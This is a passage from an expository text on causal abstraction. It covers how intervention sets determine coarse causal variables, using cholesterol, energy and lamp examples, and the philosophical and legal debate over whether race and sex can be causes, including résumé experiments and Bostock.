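A version of one of their examples shows why order matters. Two gamblers bet against each other, so their total winnings are always zero. If the second drops out and the first finds another opponent, the total varies. In a coarse model, the total might vary when left alone, and somebody might be able to set it to zero. All the probabilities match if we translate "leave the gamblers alone" into "set the total to zero", and "remove the second gambler" into "leave the total alone". But the untouched gamblers then correspond to a system in which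 somebody has intervened, which the requirement to preserve order rules out.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages pass the test in linear models where every cause has the same total effect, summed over the outcomes. Suppose W₁ adds twice its value to Z₁ and once its value to Z₂, while W₂ adds three times its value to Z₂ only. Each has a total effect of 3, so the average of Z is always three times the average of W. Setting W₁ to 4 and W₂ to 0 gives outcomes of 8 and 4, while setting them to 1 and 3 gives outcomes of 2 and 10. In both cases the average of W is 2 and the average of Z is 6.

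The theorem allows interventions that set all the W variables together, or all the Z variables, but not an intervention on W₁ alone. Setting W₁ while W₂ keeps varying does not fix the average, so no hard intervention in the coarse model corresponds to it. Rubenstein and colleagues state that none of their examples would remain exact with a larger set of interventions. The pencils and pens example fails for a different reason, since a pen adds five times as much revenue as a pencil.

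Nonlinear effects cause a further problem. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies measurements that add up gene activity over many cells. Suppose that within each cell the activity of gene X affects that of gene Y, which affects that of gene Z, and that X has no other influence on Z. Once we know Y in a cell, also knowing X does not help us predict Z. This need not hold for the totals if the effects are nonlinear.

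Suppose that, in each cell, Y is the square of X and Z is the square of Y. In one sample of two cells, X is 5 and 0, so Y is 25 and 0, and Z is 625 and 0. In another, X is 3 and 4, so Y is 9 and 16, and Z is 81 and 256. Y totals 25 in both samples, but X totals 5 in the first and 7 in the second, and Z totals 625 in the first and 337 in the second. A researcher who saw only these totals could conclude that X affects Z by a route that bypasses Y. If Z were simply twice Y in each cell, it would total 50 in both samples. The paper proves that linear systems of this kind preserve independences such as that between X and Z given Y, and that nonlinear ones generally do not.

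### Too few interventions make unrelated models match

Because the test applies only to allowed interventions, a short list makes it easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern take this to an extreme. Suppose one model describes a lamp that is certain to light, another describes an election that the mayor is certain to win, and the only allowed intervention in each is to do nothing. Let τ translate every state of the lamp into "the mayor wins". Translating the lamp model's outcome then gives exactly what the election model predicts, so the equation holds for the one allowed intervention. A similar map works in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, although the two are unrelated.

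Beckers and Halpern conclude that exact transformation is too permissive, so they add requirements. The match must hold whatever the probabilities of the outside factors, and τ must reach every state of the coarse model, which rules out translating everything into a single state. The result still depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. For example, A might determine B in one model and B determine A in another, with A and B always equal in both. If doing nothing is the only allowed intervention, the two models pass even the stricter test, because the test then doesn't cover changes to A or B.

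Choosing ω separately from τ creates another loophole. We can picture one of their examples as two houses with two lamps each. In the first house, the second lamp always follows the first, while in the second house the lamps are independent. The allowed interventions are switching the first lamp on or off in the first house, and switching both lamps on or both off in the second. If ω translates "switch the first lamp on" into "switch both on", each house counts as a version of the other. But τ leaves the states of the lamps unchanged, so one would expect ω to leave the interventions unchanged too.

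### How the map between states selects its interventions

Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by letting τ determine ω. An intervention that sets some detailed variables leaves only certain detailed states possible, and τ maps these to coarse states. If the resulting states are exactly those that some coarse intervention leaves possible, the two interventions correspond. If no coarse intervention matches, Beckers and Halpern exclude the detailed one.

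Setting LDL to 160 and leaving HDL open allows any total cholesterol from 160 upwards. No intervention on the total leaves exactly those values possible, so setting LDL alone is excluded. Setting LDL to 160 and HDL to 50 allows only a total of 210, so it corresponds to setting the total to 210. In the model of 99 voters in three groups, the map selects interventions on the advertisements, as before, and interventions that set all 33 votes in a group at once. For the averages in Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem, it selects exactly the interventions they listed by hand.

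This makes the intervention set look less arbitrary, since choosing the coarse states also determines the list of interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) later extended the idea to soft interventions. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also does without a separate map between interventions, in a framework that starts from probabilities instead of equations.

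However, the selected list does not guarantee that the coarse model works. The selection for total cholesterol includes setting LDL to 160 and HDL to 50, and setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 80. Both give a total of 210, but the risks of heart disease differ. Beckers and Halpern call a coarse model a strong abstraction if it agrees with the detailed model on every intervention that the map selects, and if every intervention in the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed one. Total cholesterol is therefore not a strong abstraction of LDL and HDL when the outcome is heart disease.

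Their energy example fails in a less obvious way. The detailed model describes an object by its mass, velocity and height, and the coarse model by its kinetic energy (½ × mass × velocity²) and its potential energy (9.81 × mass × height). Suppose somebody sets only the mass, to 2 kilograms. With the right velocity and height, the object could still have any combination of energies, so the map translates "set the mass to 2" into "do nothing". But an object of 1 kilogram, moving at 1 meter per second at a height of 1 meter, has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 of potential energy. Setting its mass to 2 kilograms doubles both, while the coarse model predicts no change.

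Beckers and Halpern restore agreement by forbidding the intervention. They allow only doing nothing or setting mass, velocity and height all at once. They call the energy model with this restriction "sensible and useful".

The interventional quotient shows what the restriction does. Let the outcome be the two energies just after the intervention, and take two objects:

| Object | Mass | Velocity | Height | Kinetic energy | Potential energy | Energies after setting the mass to 2 |
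|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 kg | 2 m/s | 4 m | 2 J | 39.24 J | 4 J and 78.48 J |
| Second | 4 kg | 1 m/s | 1 m | 2 J | 39.24 J | 1 J and 19.62 J |

The two objects have the same energies if left alone. They also have the same energies after someone sets all three variables, because nothing of their earlier states remains. They therefore share a cell under Beckers and Halpern's list of interventions, whose quotient groups objects exactly by their two energies. If the list also includes setting the mass alone, the objects fall into different cells. The energy model is the right description for someone who never changes the mass alone, but not for a balloon crew, who do so whenever they throw out a sandbag.

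Some coarse interventions are missing for a better reason. Nobody could carry them out even in principle, so leaving them off the list loses nothing. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and a coarse model that counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are black too. Setting one count can therefore limit the values the other can take. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, similarly ask what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant.

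### Restricting the interventions or refining the model

When a coarse model conflicts with a list of interventions, one can shorten the list or make the model more detailed. Shortening the list is sometimes clearly right. For example, heating a gas on a stove can change the motions of its molecules in an enormous number of ways, but the person heating it cannot choose among them. A model of temperature and pressure can therefore leave out interventions on single molecules without omitting anything that person could do.

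Shortening the list of allowed interventions can lead to almost any conclusion about total cholesterol. Suppose the allowed diets change only LDL, so HDL stays at 50. Then risk = 10 + 0.1 × (total − 180), and total cholesterol is a faithful coarse variable that promotes heart disease. If the allowed diets change only HDL, risk = 10 − 0.2 × (total − 180), and total cholesterol is an equally faithful variable that protects against it. Each model is exact for its own list, but neither is useful to a patient who can choose both kinds of food.

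The order of the choices also matters. People learn something about cholesterol if they first find out which interventions are available and then check that total cholesterol works for all of them. If they instead start with total cholesterol and remove interventions until it works, they are disqualifying interventions because of their results, as Sofia did with Omar's actions. The set that remains is not evidence that total cholesterol is the right way to group patients. The same applies to a set selected using a map between states.

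Rubenstein and colleagues recommend replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL. This resolves the conflict between the diets, but the new variables may have the same problem. Several drugs that raise HDL have failed to prevent heart attacks in clinical trials, which suggests either that HDL protects less than researchers had thought or that its effect depends on how a treatment raises it. If the effect depends on the treatment, HDL would need to be split as well.

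Refinement also makes estimation harder. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) notes that researchers use aggregated treatments because they simplify the analysis, need less data and give more precise estimates. But the effect of one more unit of the total can be hard to interpret, because comparing people with different totals may mix in incongruent comparisons, where one part is higher and another is lower. A patient with LDL of 130 and HDL of 80 has a higher total than one with LDL of 150 and HDL of 30, but a lower LDL, so comparing them does not show the effect of adding either kind of cholesterol. Randomization alone does not remove this difficulty, since the paper establishes its results for the ideal case in which everyone is comparable, as in a randomized experiment.

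Another remedy is to keep a single coarse variable but choose a better one. Chalupka and colleagues build macro-variables from the cells of the causal partition, so every detailed way of producing a value has the same effect. For the invented risk formula, that variable is LDL − 2 × HDL, and setting it to 30 has the same effect on risk however the patient's diet achieves it. But the variable suits only the outcome it was built for. If LDL also caused strokes and HDL did not affect them, a model of both diseases would need LDL and HDL separately.

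A person who refines the model has to stop somewhere, and the natural place is the interventional quotient. That quotient depends on a list of interventions, so the person still needs a list, but chooses it first and derives the states from it.

Beckers and colleagues drop the requirement of exactness and instead measure how far a coarse model's predictions are from those of the detailed one. This fits scientific practice, since the ideal gas law is useful although no real gas obeys it exactly. For a total cholesterol of 210, the single prediction that minimises the largest error across the three diets is a risk of 8.5 per cent, which is wrong by 4.5 points for two of them. If nine patients in ten follow the diet that raises LDL and the rest follow the one that raises HDL, the average risk is 12.1 per cent. Predicting that average would be much more accurate than predicting 8.5 per cent for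 most patients, but much less accurate for the rest.

Zhu and colleagues object that measuring the error requires weights for the detailed interventions, and that people will find it hard to agree on them when there are many variables and possible interventions. Giving an intervention a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving it out, so choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the intervention set, but with more options.

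## Whether race and sex can be intervened on

Many statisticians doubt that anyone could intervene on race or sex. Total cholesterol poses a different problem, because doctors can change it in several ways and must say which one they mean. If nobody could change a person's race, even in a hypothetical experiment, then no intervention set can contain an intervention on race. Yet a worker who says an employer rejected her because of her race seems to be making a causal claim, and courts and social scientists treat it as one.

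### Holland's rule

The best-known argument that race is not a cause comes from the statistician Paul Holland. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland 1986) uses potential outcomes, written Y(x) in the dispute about obesity. For a treatment t and an alternative c, the effect of t on a person is Y(t) − Y(c), the difference between the outcomes the person would have under each. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so experimenters compare the average outcomes of two groups, but the definition still requires both outcomes to exist for each person.

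Holland therefore requires that each person be "potentially exposable" to either treatment. A student could have had different schooling, so schooling can cause a test score. On his view, the student's race or gender is an attribute, whose value could not have been different for that student, so there is no second potential outcome to subtract and no effect. His motto was "no causation without manipulation", which he coined with the statistician Donald Rubin, according to Greiner in *Causation and Manipulation*. The manipulation can be hypothetical, so it doesn't matter if ethics or practical obstacles rule out the experiment.

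Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, still gives race a role in research through its interaction with variables that are causes. For example, a training program might raise the earnings of white workers more than those of Black workers. The program is the cause, and the size of its effect depends on race.

Race can still play a substantial role in grouping states, because in the test P(Y | s, do(i)) it can be part of the state s without being part of the intervention i. If the program gets white applicants jobs and does nothing for Black ones, the test puts the two groups in different cells, although nobody has changed anyone's race. Holland's rule removes race from the intervention set but not from the description of the micro-states. The rule does exclude questions about what would have happened to a particular applicant if she had been white.

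### Replies that race and sex are causes

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument that race is not a cause. On this argument, race is a necessary property of a person, so she could not have been of another race. Statements about what would have happened if she had been are therefore at most trivially true. This leaves the effect of race undefined, and anything without a defined effect is not a cause. Marcellesi denies that race is a necessary property and that a cause must have a defined effect.

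Marcellesi disputes the last step with one of Holland's own examples. Holland thinks a pupil's performance in primary school cannot be a treatment, because it is hard to conceive of an experiment that assigns it. But performance clearly affects which secondary school the pupil attends, for instance by determining which schools will admit her. Marcellesi concludes that some real causes fall outside Holland's method.

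He argues that the first step is confused. The definition of an effect requires that the person could have been otherwise, but not that an experiment could have made her so. He also describes an experiment that would assign race. Thirty days after conception, researchers would randomly assign embryos' genes through genetic engineering and their surroundings by swapping embryos between mothers. If a person's race depends only on biology and environment, this would assign race too. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it doesn't seem to break any law of nature.

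Marcellesi concedes that the experiment fails for anyone who thinks race depends on a person's biological parents. This is a large concession, since most accounts of race refer to descent. The experiment also changes the whole life that leads up to a job application, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know how the employer would have treated her if she had applied with the same record and a different race.

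Others have defended race and sex as causes. The philosopher Clark Glymour and the epidemiologist Maria Glymour titled a 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier exchange in which Marini and Singer answered Holland that a theory of causation needs both what happens to people and what they are like. Pearl gives the same answer he gave about obesity. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) summarises his argument that setting a variable in a model does not require a human agent, so we can set gender in a model just as we can set the moon's pull on the tides.

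Pearl's answer makes the effect of gender well defined in a given model, but a question about hiring can still have more than one answer. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives an example in which T is 1 for men and 0 for women, X is work experience and Y is the score an employer gives an application:

X = αT + U, and Y = X + βT + V.

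U and V stand for everything else that affects experience and the score. α is how much more experience men have than equally able women because of unequal opportunities, and β is how much the employer favors men over women with the same experience. Suppose α is 3 and β is 2. An analyst who sets gender in the model and lets experience change with it finds an effect of 5 points. Another, who uses potential outcomes and the standard assumptions for comparing people with the same experience, finds an effect of 2. If the employer were impartial (β = 0), the first analyst would still find an effect of 3 and the second would find none.

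Both analysts have the same data, and both describe their result as the effect of gender. In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) draws a moderate conclusion from such cases. He suggests that when nobody can manipulate a property, this often indicates that causal claims about it are unclear or need disambiguation.

### Perceptions, components and signals

One way to make the claim precise is to replace race with something researchers can change. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that studies of discrimination should examine perceived race. The experiment is then on the employer, who could have taken an applicant to be Black or white. This fits Holland's rule. It also fixes when the intervention happens, so everything that happened to the applicant before the employer formed an impression stays as it was.

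Marcellesi objects that replacing race with perceived race is ad hoc, because by the same reasoning researchers should replace education with perceived education. This objection is weak, since an employer does respond to what she believes about an applicant's education. His other objections are stronger. Average wages result from the decisions of many employers, so it is unclear whose perception would cause a wage gap. It is also unclear what makes an employer perceive someone as Black if race itself causes nothing. If skin color does, and it does not match race perfectly, the employer will mistreat some people outside the racial group and spare some within it. Marcellesi would call this discrimination by skin color.

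Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of components such as a name, a neighborhood or a way of speaking. Researchers can change some of these components, though not the whole bundle. Suk and Lyu take a similar approach to unfair exam questions. In the late 1980s, a mathematics question about basketball in the SAT, an American college admission test, had the largest gap between the sexes on that exam, with about 27 per cent more boys than girls answering it correctly. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have done with the exposure to sport that is typical of boys, which a school could provide, rather than how she would have done if she had been a boy.

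The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that there may be no manipulation that changes only a person's race, but he still treats race as the cause. Researchers can instead manipulate a signal of race, such as a name, as if they were changing race, and learn about the effect race has through that signal. In a preprint of the paper, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, he adds that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and normative matter.

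The three proposals often lead to the same experiment, in which researchers change the name on a job application. They disagree about what else counts as an intervention. If race is a bundle, changing the neighborhood is as much an intervention on a part of race as changing the name. On Weinberger's view, neither the name nor the neighborhood is part of race, and each is useful only as far as the employer can infer race from it.

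### What the résumé experiment changed

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Employers called back about 9.7 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a better résumé also raised the number of callbacks more for white names than for Black ones.

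The intervention changed the name on a résumé just before an employer read it. It changed nobody's race, since the applicants did not exist, and it left their listed education, work history and address the same. Because the names were assigned at random, the difference in callbacks is good evidence that the names caused it. Calling this racial discrimination requires a further step, because a name may suggest social class or foreignness as well as race. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) notes that researchers must translate experimental results into claims about discrimination because they cannot assign race itself.

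Greiner and Rubin's proposal makes one such translation possible. Some employers may read "Emily" and "Lakisha" as being of the same race, and the names then tell us nothing about how those employers respond to race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives a formula for the others:

effect of perceived race = (effect of the name on callbacks) ÷ (effect of the name on perceived race).

If the names changed the perceived race for 80 per cent of employers, the difference of 3.2 percentage points would become 4 points among those employers. The formula assumes that no employer reads the names the wrong way round, and that the name affects callbacks only through what the employer perceives about the applicant. It also assumes that a name does not change an employer's view of anything else about the applicant if it does not change her view of the applicant's race. Most résumé studies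 measure perceived race in a separate sample of people or not at all, so they can estimate only the numerator of the fraction.

### Changing the category itself

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu deny that these experiments isolate race. On their view, race is a social category, and what makes someone Black or white in a given society includes where people of that category live, how the police treat them and what names they have. These facts make up the category rather than result from it, as the motions of a gas's molecules make up its temperature. An experimenter who changes race while holding these facts fixed has therefore not compared the two categories as they exist.

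Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a prosecutor who reads arrest files to decide whether to charge people. Suppose a researcher compares a Black and a white arrestee with matching files, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the Black arrestee is "expected" there and the white one is not, so the same address means different things in the two files. If the researcher instead compares a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white one on the wealthy Upper East Side, the addresses have the same meaning but are no longer the same place.

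Mossé and colleagues restate the objection in terms of modularity, the requirement that we can intervene on one variable in a causal model without thereby intervening on the others. A model that contains both the redness of the pigeon's card and its scarlet shade fails this requirement, and so does a model that contains both race and names, if names partly constitute race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that racial discrimination cannot be defined as the effect of a treatment.

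Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020) make the same argument about sex in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us about Sex and Causes*. They discuss *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which the US Supreme Court decided that year. An employer had fired a gay man. US law forbids firing people because of their sex, so the Court asked whether he would have kept his job if only his sex had been different.

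| | Sex | Attracted to | Same-sex attraction | Fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | man | men | yes | yes |
| Majority's comparison | woman | men | no | no |
| Dissenters' comparison | woman | women | yes | yes |

The majority imagined changing the employee's sex while holding fixed that he was attracted to men, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters instead held fixed that he was attracted to people of his own sex, and found none. Each side claimed to change only his sex. But changing his sex must also change either which sex he is attracted to or whether he is attracted to his own sex, so the phrase "only his sex" doesn't settle which comparison to make. Dembroff and colleagues object to both comparisons because both treat sex as separable from the social norms about whom men and women should love.

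They propose a constitutive explanation instead of a causal one. If we ask why a girl called Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*, the answer "because she is a child" refers to the norms that go with being a child, not to her age in years. An experiment that changed her age but kept those norms and her parents' behavior the same would not test that explanation.

This is a strong objection to the claim that an experiment with matched files measures *the* effect of race. It is a weaker objection to the experiment itself, because the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study did treat otherwise identical résumés differently, whatever race turns out to consist of.

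### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard think that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right about modularity but wrong to give up on causal models. They trace the problem to putting race and its constituents in the same model, so they use two models. The detailed model contains attributes such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and neighborhood, and the coarse model contains race. A map from the detailed model to the coarse one specifies which combinations of attributes make up each race. We can't change race without changing some of its constituents, just as we can't change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules. This doesn't violate modularity, which only has to hold within each model.

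To interpret the résumé experiment, they assign each résumé the most common race among all the people who could have it. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes this group of people and usually also its most common race. If the coarse and detailed models predict the same effects for every such change, the difference in callbacks between the résumés is the effect of race.

That condition is essentially the test for exact transformations that total cholesterol failed, and race may fail it too. Mossé and colleagues point out that replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, would also change the most common race among people with that résumé, and may affect callbacks by a different amount than replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". They therefore allow approximate agreement, and say that whether race is tenable as a cause depends on whether it groups the detailed attributes in an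 explanatory way, which they regard as largely an empirical question. Their solution removes the logical obstacle to modeling race as a cause, but it doesn't show that race is a good coarse variable for employers' decisions, and they don't claim that it does.

When the agreement fails, the coarse variable can sometimes be split, as cholesterol is split into LDL and HDL. For the *Bostock* case, Mossé and colleagues suggest a gender variable with four values, which separates men from women and, within each group, those who conform to the norms for their gender from those who do not. A variable with only two values would group gay men with other men, even if employers treat them very differently.

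Even a good map doesn't determine which people experimenters should compare. Suppose a man and a woman with identical qualifications both wear skirts and make-up to job interviews. A critic could object that the study ignores the fact that clothing is part of gender. Mossé and colleagues reply that the researcher may agree and still hold clothing fixed deliberately, to compare how employers treat men who break gender norms and women who follow them. Whether this is the relevant comparison is a moral question about who deserves similar treatment. Similarly, a pair of matched résumés may represent a large group of typical white applicants and a tiny group of unusual Black ones.

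They also find a causal reading of the explanation about Oona. We can ask whether she could watch the program if she were an adult, with everything that being an adult involves, or whether she could watch it if the norms of childhood were different. Both questions are causal, but they call for different interventions. The first intervention moves one person from one category to another, while the second changes the map between the detailed attributes and the category. A school that wanted to act on the answers would do different things depending on which question it asked.

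### A family of race effects

Leavitt questions an assumption that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu share with many of the experimenters they criticise, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. He describes each file by a pair (z, v), where z is the race it states and v is everything else, such as address and criminal record. If y(z, v) is what a prosecutor would do on reading the file, every difference of the form

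y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

is an effect of race, whether or not v and v′ are the same. Each compares what the same decision-maker would do on meeting one person or another, so each is causal in Holland's sense.

Researchers then average these differences. The all-else-equal effect uses pairs in which v and v′ are the same. The within-race effect gives each race its typical distribution of addresses and records. Mixed effects fall between these two, holding some features fixed and letting others vary. For example, a US Institute of Medicine report defined racial disparities in health care as differences that patients' needs and preferences don't explain. Researchers who follow it hold health constant across the groups but leave income differences as they are.

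Leavitt argues that the same randomized experiment can estimate all of these effects. The experiment is valid only if every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each kind of file. If prosecutors in heavily policed areas received more files on Black arrestees and were also quicker to charge, the results would be misleading. Researchers usually make race independent of the address in the file as well, and describe this as removing confounding. According to Leavitt, this does not make the experiment more valid and only means that it estimates the all-else-equal effect.

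Leavitt applies this to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024), in which Hispanic adults in the United States heard a recorded speech by an invented candidate and rated him on a scale from 0 to 1. The written introduction called him either Josh Martin, who was white, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish in an American or a native accent, and the recordings were the same for both candidates. Leavitt takes his weights from the accents of the 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

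| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Share of both groups together | 48% | 52% |

The all-else-equal effect compares the candidates accent by accent, and then averages with the weights in the last row:

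0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01.

The within-race effect gives each candidate the accents of his own group:

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.05 to 0.03 for the first measure and 0.04 to 0.15 for the second. Hispanic voters therefore show no preference on the first measure but prefer a Hispanic candidate on the second.

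A native accent raises a candidate's rating by about 0.13, whether the candidate is Hispanic or Anglo, while the name and label make almost no difference once the accent is fixed. The within-race effect is therefore the effect of accent multiplied by how much more common a native accent is among Hispanic candidates. Whether to call it a preference for Hispanic candidates depends on whether speaking Spanish with a native accent is part of being Hispanic. Leavitt accepts this, and says that choosing between the effects is a claim about what the category is.

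Using perceived race gives a different pattern again. The name and label changed the perceived race for 86 per cent of people who heard the speech in English, and those people rated a candidate they took to be Hispanic 0.14 higher than one they took to be white (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.20). Leavitt found no detectable effect with either Spanish accent. The accents also changed whom people took to be Hispanic. When the Anglo candidate spoke with a native Spanish accent, 35 per cent of listeners thought he was Hispanic, compared with 8 per cent when he spoke English.

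Leavitt, like Mossé and colleagues, lets other attributes change along with race, but they disagree about what determines a person's race. For Leavitt, it is actual or presumed descent, so he can pair any race with any set of attributes. A white arrestee in Brownsville, for example, is still white, just unusual among white arrestees. On the accounts that Mossé and colleagues want to accommodate, the attributes help determine race, so changing enough of them can change a person's race.

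### Which applicants count as alike

We can compare these positions as intervention sets by imagining an employer who calls back 12 in 100 applicants if nothing on the résumé suggests to her that the applicant is Black, and 8 in 100 if the name or address does. An extra qualification adds 4 callbacks per 100 applicants with white-sounding names and none for the others, a larger difference than Bertrand and Mullainathan found. The table shows callbacks per 100 applicants after a change to the résumé.

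| Résumé | Leave alone | Add a qualification | Change name to Greg | Change to an address in a white area | Change name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg, white area | 12 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Greg, Black area | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Jamal, white area | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Jamal, Black area | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Every list below also contains "leave alone".

| Interventions on the list | Whose approach it fits | Which résumés count as alike |
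|---|---|---|
| Add a qualification | Holland, with race as a condition and not a cause | The two Jamals |
| Change the name | Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, and Weinberger's signals | The two résumés from the Black area |
| Change the name, change the address | Sen and Wasow's components | None |
| Change name and address together | Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's category, if it can be an intervention at all | All except Greg from the white area |

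Greg from the Black area and Jamal from the white area match on the last list and differ on all the others. The employer and the employer's habits are the same throughout.

Greiner and Rubin's list of interventions contains changes to the race the employer perceives. In this example, it gives the same cells as the last row, because the employer responds to the address only as a clue to race. If she also disliked the long commute from the Black area, making her believe an applicant was white would not remove that disadvantage, so the résumés from the two areas would fall in different cells.

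Leavitt's effects are averages over comparisons between the rows. If we compare Jamal with Greg at the same address and give the two areas equal weight, the effect of race is the average of −4 and 0, or −2. If most Black applicants live in the Black area and most white ones in the white area, the within-race effect is close to −4. The all-else-equal effect is smaller because the employer also penalises Greg for living in the Black area.

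In Mossé and colleagues' analysis, whether the coarse model works depends on how résumés are mapped to race. If the map uses only the name, changing race has an effect of −4 in one area and 0 in the other, so the model fails. If it counts a résumé as Black when either the name or the address suggests it, every change of race that leaves qualifications alone has an effect of 4 or −4, and the model works. But this map classifies a white man called Greg as Black because of his address. That may accurately describe how the employer sees him, and it brings back Marcellesi's worry that the employer's categories do not match the racial groups.

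None of these lists can separate two applicants who have the same résumé and different races, because this employer sees only the résumé. If the outcome were who gets the job after an interview, the two applicants could fall in different cells even if "leave alone" were the only intervention on the list.

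## States defined by the actions an agent can take

Each list of changes to the résumés corresponded to a view of what race is. A simpler way to choose a list is to ask which person or machine will use the states, and to include every action that agent can take. The intervention set is then the agent's action repertoire, and nobody has to decide which intervention an action carries out. If the only technician in a shop is rough, "have him replace the battery" goes on the list as it is, and the knock counts as part of the action.

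### Sequences of actions

Agents act more than once, so the test should cover several actions in a row. A history is everything an agent has done and observed so far. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when, for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ of any length and every sequence of observations o₁, …, oₙ,

P(o₁, …, oₙ | h, do(a₁, …, aₙ)) = P(o₁, …, oₙ | h′, do(a₁, …, aₙ)).

This is the one-step test with longer interventions and the agent's observations as the outcome, so adding interventions can still only split cells.

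Sequences of actions reveal differences between states that single actions do not. Suppose a lamp has two batteries, only one of which powers the bulb at a time, and a swap button that connects the other one. The batteries and the connection are hidden inside the casing, and using the lamp drains no charge. There are eight micro-states, since each battery may be charged or flat and either may be connected.

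| Connected battery | Other battery | Press the switch | Press swap | Press swap, then the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | charged | lights | nothing visible | lights |
| charged | flat | lights | nothing visible | dark |
| flat | charged | dark | nothing visible | lights |
| flat | flat | dark | nothing visible | dark |

An agent that can only press the switch divides the eight micro-states into two cells, because the second battery makes no difference to anything it will see. Adding the swap button splits each cell in two, which gives four. No single action separates the first two rows, since the switch lights the lamp in both and pressing the swap button has no visible effect. To tell them apart, the agent has to press the swap button and then the switch. Which compartment holds the connected battery still makes no difference to what the agent sees, so the micro-states never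 split into more than four cells.

The agent's histories fall into more cells than the lamp's micro-states because the histories also reflect what the agent doesn't yet know. If each battery is independently charged half the time, the agent may know that a battery is charged, know that it is flat, or not know which, so two batteries give nine cells of histories.

The definition compares fixed sequences of actions, but agents usually follow plans, such as "press the switch, and if the lamp stays dark, press swap". Comparing plans would not split any cell further, because the probability that a plan leads to a particular series of observations equals the probability of that series under the fixed sequence of actions the plan would choose along the way. The shop assistant's rule did split lamps by their stickers, even though the outcome was only whether they lit. In the present test, if she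 can see the sticker, it is itself an observation, so it separates lamps before she applies any rule.

### Bisimulation, predictive states and causal states

Several fields have arrived at versions of this definition. In computer science, a partition of a system's micro-states is a bisimulation if, under every action, any two states in the same cell give the same immediate observations and have the same probability of moving to each cell. To find the coarsest bisimulation, we group states by the immediate observations they give under each action, then split any cell whose members lead to different cells under the same action, and repeat until nothing splits. For the lamp with two batteries, the first step gives two cells, lit and dark. Pressing swap moves some members of each cell to the other cell and leaves the rest where they are, so both cells split. The procedure then stops with four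 cells.

Bisimulation can distinguish states that no sequence of actions would distinguish. Suppose a machine has a "prepare" button and a "show" button that works once, after "prepare". In one mode, "prepare" tosses a coin out of sight and "show" reveals it. In the other, "prepare" does nothing, and "show" tosses the coin and reveals it. The user sees heads half the time in either mode. But after "prepare", the first mode leads to a state that will certainly show heads or one that will certainly show tails, while the second leads to a state that could show either. Bisimulation therefore separates the two modes, while the test on sequences treats them as the same. This matters if two world models must reach the same states, because they may make the same predictions about everything the user could see but differ on when the toss happens.

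Predictive state representations, which come from reinforcement learning research, describe an agent's situation by the probabilities of passing certain tests, without using hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that count as passing it. For the lamp, three tests are enough: whether it lights, whether it lights after a swap, and whether it does both in turn. If these have probabilities p, q and r, the chance that only the connected battery works is p − r, the chance that only the other one works is q − r, and the chance that neither does is 1 − p − q + r. The probability of any longer test follows from p, q and r.

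In computational mechanics, the theory behind Shalizi and Moore's coarsest partition for prediction, the causal states of an input–output process are sets of histories. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. This is the definition above with the agent's actions as inputs.

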